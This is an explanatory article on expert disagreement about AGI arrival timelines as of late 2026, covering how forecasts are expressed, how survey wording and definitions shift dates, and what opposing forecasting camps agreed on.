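# Expert disagreement about AGI timelines and how forecasters reconcile it

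## What an AGI timeline forecast says, and how far apart forecasters stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers, company founders and professional forecasters publish dates for its arrival, and as of December 2026 those dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later. Some of the people furthest apart work in the same field, read the same reports and have debated the question in public. It is hard to tell from the dates how much they disagree, because a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes.

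### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

An AGI timeline is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when AI will reach a stated milestone. For example, a hypothetical forecaster named Ada might estimate when an AI will first pass a fixed test. She gives 10% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030, 6% to 2031, and 2% to each year from 2032 to 2045 (28% in total). The remaining 20% is her probability that it happens after 2045 or never.

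Ada's modal date, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median date, by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened, is 2031, because her running total is 46% at the end of 2030 and 52% a year later. Her 25th and 75th percentiles, defined in the same way, are 2028 and 2043. A journalist could truthfully report that Ada thinks 2028 is the most likely year, that she gives even odds by 2031, or that she sees about a one-in-four chance of waiting until 2043 or longer.

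The mode comes before the median here because the milestone can arrive only a little earlier than Ada expects, but it can arrive decades later. The gap between mode and median has caused confusion in practice. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in that year. Seven months later they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

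A conditional forecast holds only under a stated assumption. Suppose someone asks Ada for her median if the AI does pass the test by 2045. Only 80 of her chances now count, so her median is the year she reaches 40 of them, which is 2030 instead of 2031. Her beliefs haven't changed. Many published AGI forecasts are conditional, often on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, and other people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat the date.

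### Who makes the forecasts

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before outsiders do. But they also raise money on the promise of those systems, and few people end up running an AI company without being optimistic about AI. Their forecasts can also be vague. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, tries to make it precise enough to test, and argues that it will probably turn out to be wrong.

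AI researchers in general know the technology and have less at stake in any one company's success. But they mostly lack practice at forecasting, and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the whole field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI authors. Their median forecast gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047.

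Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic events a year or so out. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users tend to be interested in AI, the combined forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the preceding year, although the longer trend had been towards earlier dates.

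*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer monthly surveys. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions alongside them.

Modelling groups write their assumptions down as equations and compute a date. The best known is the AI Futures Project, where several of the *AI 2027* team work. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) separates the model's output from the forecasters' "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include adjustments for whatever they think the model leaves out. An explicit model also makes surprises easy to spot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model run from August gave less than a 4% chance that AI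 research would be moving as fast by November as they now believe it is.

None of these groups has both the inside view and the forecasting record, and 80,000 Hours considers none of them especially reliable. On the most recent evidence, company leaders have forecast better than their incentives would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the leaders were only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress.

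### Forecasts as of December 2026

Several prominent forecasters revised their dates in the autumn of 2026. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reports that Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved his forecast earlier in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test" for AGI, which checks whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity.

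His co-founder Shane Legg forecasts a more modest milestone, a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

Two more forecasts come from November episodes of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

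Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor decline to give an AGI date. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose large economic and social effects take decades to arrive. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) mentions their follow-up essays, including *AGI is not a milestone*. Narayanan's 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, is the newest statement of the view, and he stands by it "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself.

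The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
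| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | The same (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Futures Project, November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 10, 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
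| Ege Erdil, November 27, 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None given | Patel |
| Ege Erdil, November 27, 2026 | An intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None given | Patel |
| Paul Christiano, November 16, 2026 | Superintelligence: AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down | Patel |
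| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None given | 24matins, Kanchwala |
| Shane Legg, interview with Hannah Fry | Minimal AGI: an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | None given | The Decoder |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, April 2025 and July 2026 | Transformative economic and social effects | Decades; no AGI date | No discontinuity such as self-improving AI | Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan |

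The fourth column matters more than it looks. The LEAP dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, so taking the assumption away pushes them later. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the experts' 50% by 2050 becomes 40%, and their 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. Even odds then fall somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough. The institute reports the median answer to each question, and no single expert need hold all of those numbers at once.)

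Three of the forecasters work at Google DeepMind, and their dates span more than a decade, so any access they have to unreleased systems has not brought them to agreement. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance within a year rather than a median. That probability is compatible with a median in 2028 or in 2035, so anyone who lists it as "Christiano: 2027" attributes to him a forecast he did not give.

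### Partial disagreement

Two people can agree about next year and still differ by decades about AGI. The LEAP survey has an unusually clear example of near-term agreement and long-term disagreement, in its forecasts of AI time horizons. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach 8 hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

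The median expert allowed about eight months for the rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4, a factor of about 2.3, but more than three years for the rise from 3.4 to 8, a factor of about 2.4. The public allowed about ten years for a slightly bigger step than the second. So all three groups expected fast growth through December and a slowdown afterwards, but they disagreed about how sharp the slowdown would be. The year-end figure can do little to settle that disagreement. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what all three groups had forecast for December.

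Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very large differences in when something happens. When growth compounds, two forecasters whose assumed rates are too close to distinguish over one year can end up far apart over ten.

Forecasters can also share a median but differ in the tails, the early and late ends of the spread. For example, a second forecaster, Ben, might share Ada's median of 2031 but give the milestone a 2% chance by the end of 2028 and be nearly sure of it by 2035. Ada gives it 26% by the end of 2028 and only 60% by 2035. They would give the same date if asked for one, but they might disagree about whether a government should have emergency plans ready by 2028.

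Erdil and Kokotajlo's forecasts show how the tails can matter more than the middle. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so they seem far apart. But Erdil also sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts that chance at over 50%. Patel, who had expected a debate, reports that neither regards this as a huge difference and that both think the world needs a workable plan either way. They disagree mainly about how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is, meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI on a roughly fixed stock of computing hardware.

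### Same event, same assumptions, same evidence?

Two forecasts in the table disagree only if they are about the same event, and mostly they are not. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the development of an AI with particular capabilities, the point at which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. DeepMind founders Legg and Hassabis also mean different things by AGI. Legg's date looks earlier than Hassabis's, but it is for a minimal kind of AGI. He expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories, three to six years later, in the early 2030s. Full AGI is closer to what Hassabis means, and Legg's date for it is later than Hassabis's. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing some fifteen forecasts, including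 Kokotajlo's, Hassabis's and Erdil's, on one milestone, the automation of most cognitive labour. Its latest figures date from April 2026, before the autumn's revisions.

Forecasters also make different assumptions. Christiano and the AI Futures Project forecast what will happen if developers keep going, whereas LEAP panelists forecast what will actually happen, so they had to allow for regulation, wars and voluntary pauses. Suppose someone accepts Christiano's one in three, but thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious slowdown that they believe would rule out superintelligence within the year. Their overall probability would be one in six, even though they agree completely with Christiano about the technology.

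The forecasters had also seen different evidence. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring. In November METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues name that report as the main reason for their new dates. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. By November the whole team thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Some of the difference between LEAP and the AI Futures Project may therefore come from news that appeared in the six months between their forecasts.

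Differences in when the forecasts were made probably don't explain most of the gap between them. LEAP's panelists have changed their views slowly so far. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Erdil gave his median of 2040 three weeks after METR's report, in a discussion with Kokotajlo. He told Patel that the evidence so far does not justify high confidence in a software-only explosion.

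## How definitions and question wording change the forecast date

Surveys are the best way to measure how much of the gap between forecasts comes from wording, because a surveyor can randomly split one group in half and ask each half a different version of a question. The two halves contain similar people with similar evidence, so a large gap between their answers comes from the wording.

### Every task or every occupation

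AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at top AI venues. It received answers from 352 of them in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The best-known result comes from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 people who answered this question gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

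AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labor" instead, meaning the point when someone could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecast for full automation of labor is 10 years later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence at the 10% mark and 69 years later at the 50% mark. Yet full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could also do every job.

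One explanation is that respondents took "full automation" to mean that employers had replaced their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation in the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both tasks and occupations, so any who considered adoption were answering a different question from the one asked.

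80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where people keep a few jobs, such as priest, even though AI is better at every task. But the instructions covered this case too, by telling respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. 80,000 Hours also says respondents may not have been thinking very carefully.

It is hard to rule out that respondents answered carelessly, because their answers conflict elsewhere too. The median respondent put the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job at 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043, but the combined forecast gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task, including AI research, by the early 2030s. Respondents also saw about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once AI could do every task, which makes it even stranger to forecast another 69 years before AI could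 do every occupation.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. People who got the occupations version gave dates for particular jobs first. Thinking about a surgeon's working day brings to mind concrete obstacles that people can easily overlook when asked about something as abstract as "every task."

AI Impacts notes that the two milestones "as always" got very different answers. In 2022, the even-odds dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they were 2047 and 2116. The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates was about five times the 13 years by which the date for tasks had moved since 2022. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "full of contradictions".

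AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers from the newest round, in 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon", so even the newest survey of this kind records what researchers believed about two years ago.

Even a single team may forecast several milestones, any of which a journalist could report as "the AGI date." In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an Automated Coder, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November the team focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they think will probably arrive in 2027. They were less confident that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

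A definition can be too strict in one way and too lax in another. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours objects that robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so this condition could delay the forecast date until long after AI can do remote office work. But none of the four conditions tests for long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

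Forecasters who use the same definition can still give very different dates. The 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 used the Metaculus definition and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. The definition can't explain this gap, but the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain part of it.

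### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. It asked a random half of respondents for the years when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probability of the milestone by each. Anyone with a settled set of probabilities should give the same curve either way.

Forecasts are inconsistent when some people are asked for a date and others for a probability. In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years. Those who were asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%, even though both groups were given the same definition.

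A difference of 20 percentage points can move the forecast date by decades. If the chance of reaching the milestone is the same every year, a 30% chance within 40 years implies even odds after about 78 years. Counting from 2016, that is 2094, compared with 2056 for the people who named a year directly. The 38-year gap is only an illustration, since it would be smaller if the yearly chance rose over time.

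Nobody knows for certain why the answers differ. Asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will, which may lead people to treat the milestone as a matter of time, while asking for a probability invites doubt about whether it will happen at all. Neither wording is obviously neutral, and the headline forecast of 2047 from 2023 combines answers to both.

The headline date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

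For example, a hypothetical respondent might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, without saying when she expects the chance to reach 50%. If the analyst assumes a constant chance each year, the curve passes close to all three points and reaches 50% after 68 years. A log-normal curve, which has a longer tail, fits slightly better and reaches 50% after 74 years. The six-year difference in her estimated median comes from the analyst's choice of curve, and it would be larger for someone whose three answers ended further below 50%.

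### Who decides that AGI has arrived

LEAP has a more detailed definition than AI Impacts. To count as AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute, a commercially available system must meet two criteria:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

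Some parts of this are easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' milestone. The AI doesn't have to do physical work, and it can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person. Other parts are harder, because the AI has to beat very good professionals and be on sale. A system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count.

Small changes to such a definition are easy to miss. A footnote to the institute's own article describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and it includes no cost limit. Someone who copied the footnote would attach the panel's dates to a different milestone from the one in the body of the article.

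No one is likely to test an AI in every office occupation, so the institute made the panel the judge. Panelists forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. This avoids the need for an enormous testing programme, but it makes the question a forecast of opinion. The panel might take years to accept a system that already qualified, or accept one too early because demonstrations impressed it. LEAP's surveys are also due to run only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 is largely hypothetical.

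The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the panel reaches such a majority before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so linear interpolation narrows the late-2050s estimate to 2057 or 2058. The same method moves the year for a 25% chance only from 2039 to about 2042.

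An earlier LEAP question caused a more serious misunderstanding. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one.

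Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, since reality might resemble it only slightly more than it resembles the other two. They also objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a party to win 40% of the vote against a single rival thinks it will almost certainly lose, not that it has a 40% chance of winning.

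The 23% reveals little about how likely any panelist thinks the rapid scenario is, because two panelists with very different beliefs could both give that answer. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that 49% and 28% will choose the other two, so she gives "rapid" no chance of being the panel's top choice. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does.

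The corrected report says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the original reading, that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of a world close to the rapid scenario. The later AGI question avoids this confusion between votes and probabilities by asking for the probability of a majority, though the panel still decides whether AGI exists.

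### The most likely year and the middle year

*AI 2027* uses a modal date in its title, meaning the single most likely year, and such a date can still be quite unlikely. According to 80,000 Hours, the project's forecast gave "superhuman coders" only about a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. A year with a 25% chance is the most likely one if every other year has a lower chance.

A mode also depends on the length of the periods the forecaster uses. Suppose someone gives 18% to 2027, 8% to each year from 2028 to 2037, and 2% to anything later. The most likely year is 2027, but the most likely half-decade is 2030 to 2034, which has 40%, compared with 34% for 2025 to 2029. Grouping the years this way doesn't change the median, which is 2031.

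By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had changed what they meant by a 2027 forecast. They announced in their title that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all", meaning that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive that year. Anyone tracking only the year would miss that their probability had risen from about one in four to better than even, and that the milestone was now more demanding, since automating research takes more than automating coding.

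### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same article, Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement. If that happens and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong because its condition will not have been met.

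AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. This assumption rules out events such as a devastating war, which LEAP's panelists had to allow for.

The conditions a question assumes can change a forecast from likely to unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if developers go at full speed. She also sees a 40% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the probability to 10%. Her overall probability is 40% (0.6 × 60% plus 0.4 × 10%). She could truthfully say that AGI is likely by the end of 2028 if asked to assume full-speed development, and that it is unlikely if asked without that condition.

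"If nobody slows down" is ambiguous. It might mean "if we could somehow prevent a slowdown" or "if we look back and find that there wasn't one". The two readings can give different forecasts because people are more likely to slow down if rapid progress frightens them. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that AGI arrives by 2028 only if progress is fast and nobody intervenes to slow it. Governments and companies would intervene 60% of the time if progress were fast, but only 10% of the time if it were slow.

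If we stipulate that no slowdown can happen, the chance of AGI by 2028 is 50%. If we instead learn that no slowdown happened, the chance drops to 31%, because a lack of intervention is evidence that there was little to be alarmed about. Forecasters who say "assuming no slowdown" usually seem to mean the stipulation, but few of them say so.

### A checklist for comparing two forecasts

The AI Impacts forecast of 2047 and the LEAP forecast of 2050 have little in common, although the three-year gap makes the two groups of experts appear to agree. The questions in the left-hand column can be used to compare these forecasts or any other pair.

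| What to check | AI Impacts, 2023 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the AI be able to do? | Every task, better than human workers | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional |
| How much may it cost? | Less than human workers | Up to five times the equivalent human labor |
| Must it be on sale? | No, it only has to be feasible | Yes |
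| Who decides whether it has arrived? | No named judge | A majority of LEAP panelists |
| Did people give years or probabilities? | Half gave years, half gave probabilities | A probability for the period before 2100, then years |
| Is the date a mode, a median or something else? | The year when the combined curve reaches 50% | The median of the experts' median years |
| What does the forecast assume? | No major disruption to science | AGI arrives before 2100 |
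| When did people answer? | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |

Some of these differences are easy to correct for. Removing LEAP's condition moves its date to the late 2050s, about a decade after the AI Impacts date. Correcting for others requires asking forecasters new questions. For example, nobody can work out from the 2023 survey what its respondents would have said about an AI that does only office work at five times the cost of a person.

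Two forecasters who can talk to each other have the easier option of agreeing on a single statement to forecast, such as "by December 31, 2030, a company will sell an AI that meets both LEAP criteria", naming a judge, and deciding whether to allow for slowdowns. Each then writes down a probability before seeing the other's.

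## What opposing forecasters agreed on when they compared views

Several forecasters who disagree about AGI have compared their predictions with each other, and two of these exchanges are detailed enough to check. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make opposing forecasts, and in November 2025 writers from both sides published an essay listing what they agreed on. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their forecasts on a podcast. Both times the two sides agreed on more than people had expected, but some of the essay's points of agreement were out of date within a year.

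### A two-day search for disagreement

Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan had looked for common ground before. In November 2024, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* brought them together on a podcast that aimed to avoid a debate. The following April, each man and his co-authors published the work that made their view famous, coincidentally two weeks apart.

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended, as did Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on machine learning security. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to everyone's surprise, found none. They still disagreed sharply about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years overlapped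 a great deal.

Carlini then brought in Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and drafted an article based on conversations at CSET, at a conference called The Curve and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The authors first settled on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. This is more demanding than LEAP's definition of AGI.

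| Shared prediction | Reservations of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Reservations of Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, a single AI may match or beat human experts on the standard benchmarks of 2025 | Some of these benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean AI can do the job; people will beat the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
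| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | Developers will probably fix such flaws within 10 years, and plausibly within five | Fixing them will probably take much longer |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029; early that year people will still do most jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently | They agree "only barely": their medians for strong AGI are 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | They don't expect strong AGI any time soon, and think it would need slow feedback from the real world, which a lab can't supply |
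| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Something more important than any previous technology will follow soon afterwards | The speed of adoption will limit AI's effects, as it did with earlier technologies |

Some of these predictions are weaker than they look, because almost nothing could prove them wrong. The authors thought it "possible" that AI would saturate the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book flights reliably in 2029.

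The claim that strong AGI will "probably not" arrive before 2029 is easier to test, but people with very different beliefs can agree with it. Someone with a median of 2030 might put the chance at 35%, and someone who expects it to take decades might put it at 1%. A search for strong disagreements could miss this difference, because the person at 35% doesn't hold a strong view about what will happen by 2029.

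The authors also agreed on a good deal of policy. They think nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. They therefore want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to build safeguards that work even if it is. They think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons.

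They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and lawmakers to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to build the technical expertise to follow all this and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to prevent one. They think it is generally good for useful AI products to spread through the economy.

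The forecasters differ over how much alignment matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps, but they think other ways of controlling AI will also help manage its effects. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems, but they expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

### How the predictions look in December 2026

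The benchmark prediction is doing well. The benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), SWE-Bench (real software problems), and the ARC-AGI puzzles. The earliest deadline is still a year away, and Todd found that AI has been running ahead of most forecasts. There is a separate dispute over how much such scores reveal about AI's ability to do real work.

It is too early to grade the prediction about everyday errands, but there is slight evidence for it. The evidence is indirect, because neither of the writers cited here tested whether an AI can do an errand such as booking a flight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be intelligent but a step backwards in many kinds of usefulness. Patel has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He repeated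 the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), even though he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The *AI 2027* side no longer seems to believe the essay's prediction that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, which has two years left to run. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is close to the essay's definition of strong AGI. The chance that it arrives before 2029 must be higher, and a forecaster at 35% would need to add just over 15 percentage points for 2028 to think it more likely than not. But the new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition the essay didn't include.

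Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved so much that he could have signed the prediction only at certain times. When he and his co-authors began writing *AI 2027*, its dates were similar to his median, as Lifland recalled in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median for strong AGI was 2028, so he couldn't have said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November, events since April and improvements to the team's forecasting model had moved his median to 2030. He could sign then, though he probably wouldn't a year later.

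### What it means to discover science independently

The prediction that AI won't be able to "independently discover new science" by early 2029 already looks doubtful. De Toffoli and Duede list the year's main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds more AI-driven solutions to open problems.

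On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Whether the shared prediction has failed depends on the meaning of "independently", which the authors didn't define. It might mean "without human help". Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). This suggests that Alpöge kept up for some of the way, so the Riemann proof wouldn't count by this standard. But most human discoveries wouldn't count either, because scientists get help from colleagues.

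"Independently" might also rule out borrowing from other people's unpublished work. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year on the problem with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a running thread begun that year, when OpenAI's researchers told Buckmaster about their model's proof, he asked whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions where he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts. Outsiders can't judge a model's independence in this sense without knowing what it trained on.

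A stricter standard would require the AI to choose the question. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not meet that standard, because a mathematician posed it in 1859.

De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people insight, and the Riemann proof doesn't. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and nobody has read it all. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge published a four-page paper and held back a 250,000-page AI-written draft that he considered "slop". Lean's community certified the proof within a day, so the theorem is true, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why". This is a good reason to look for a better proof, but it has little bearing on the prediction, which was about what AI can do rather than what people learn from it.

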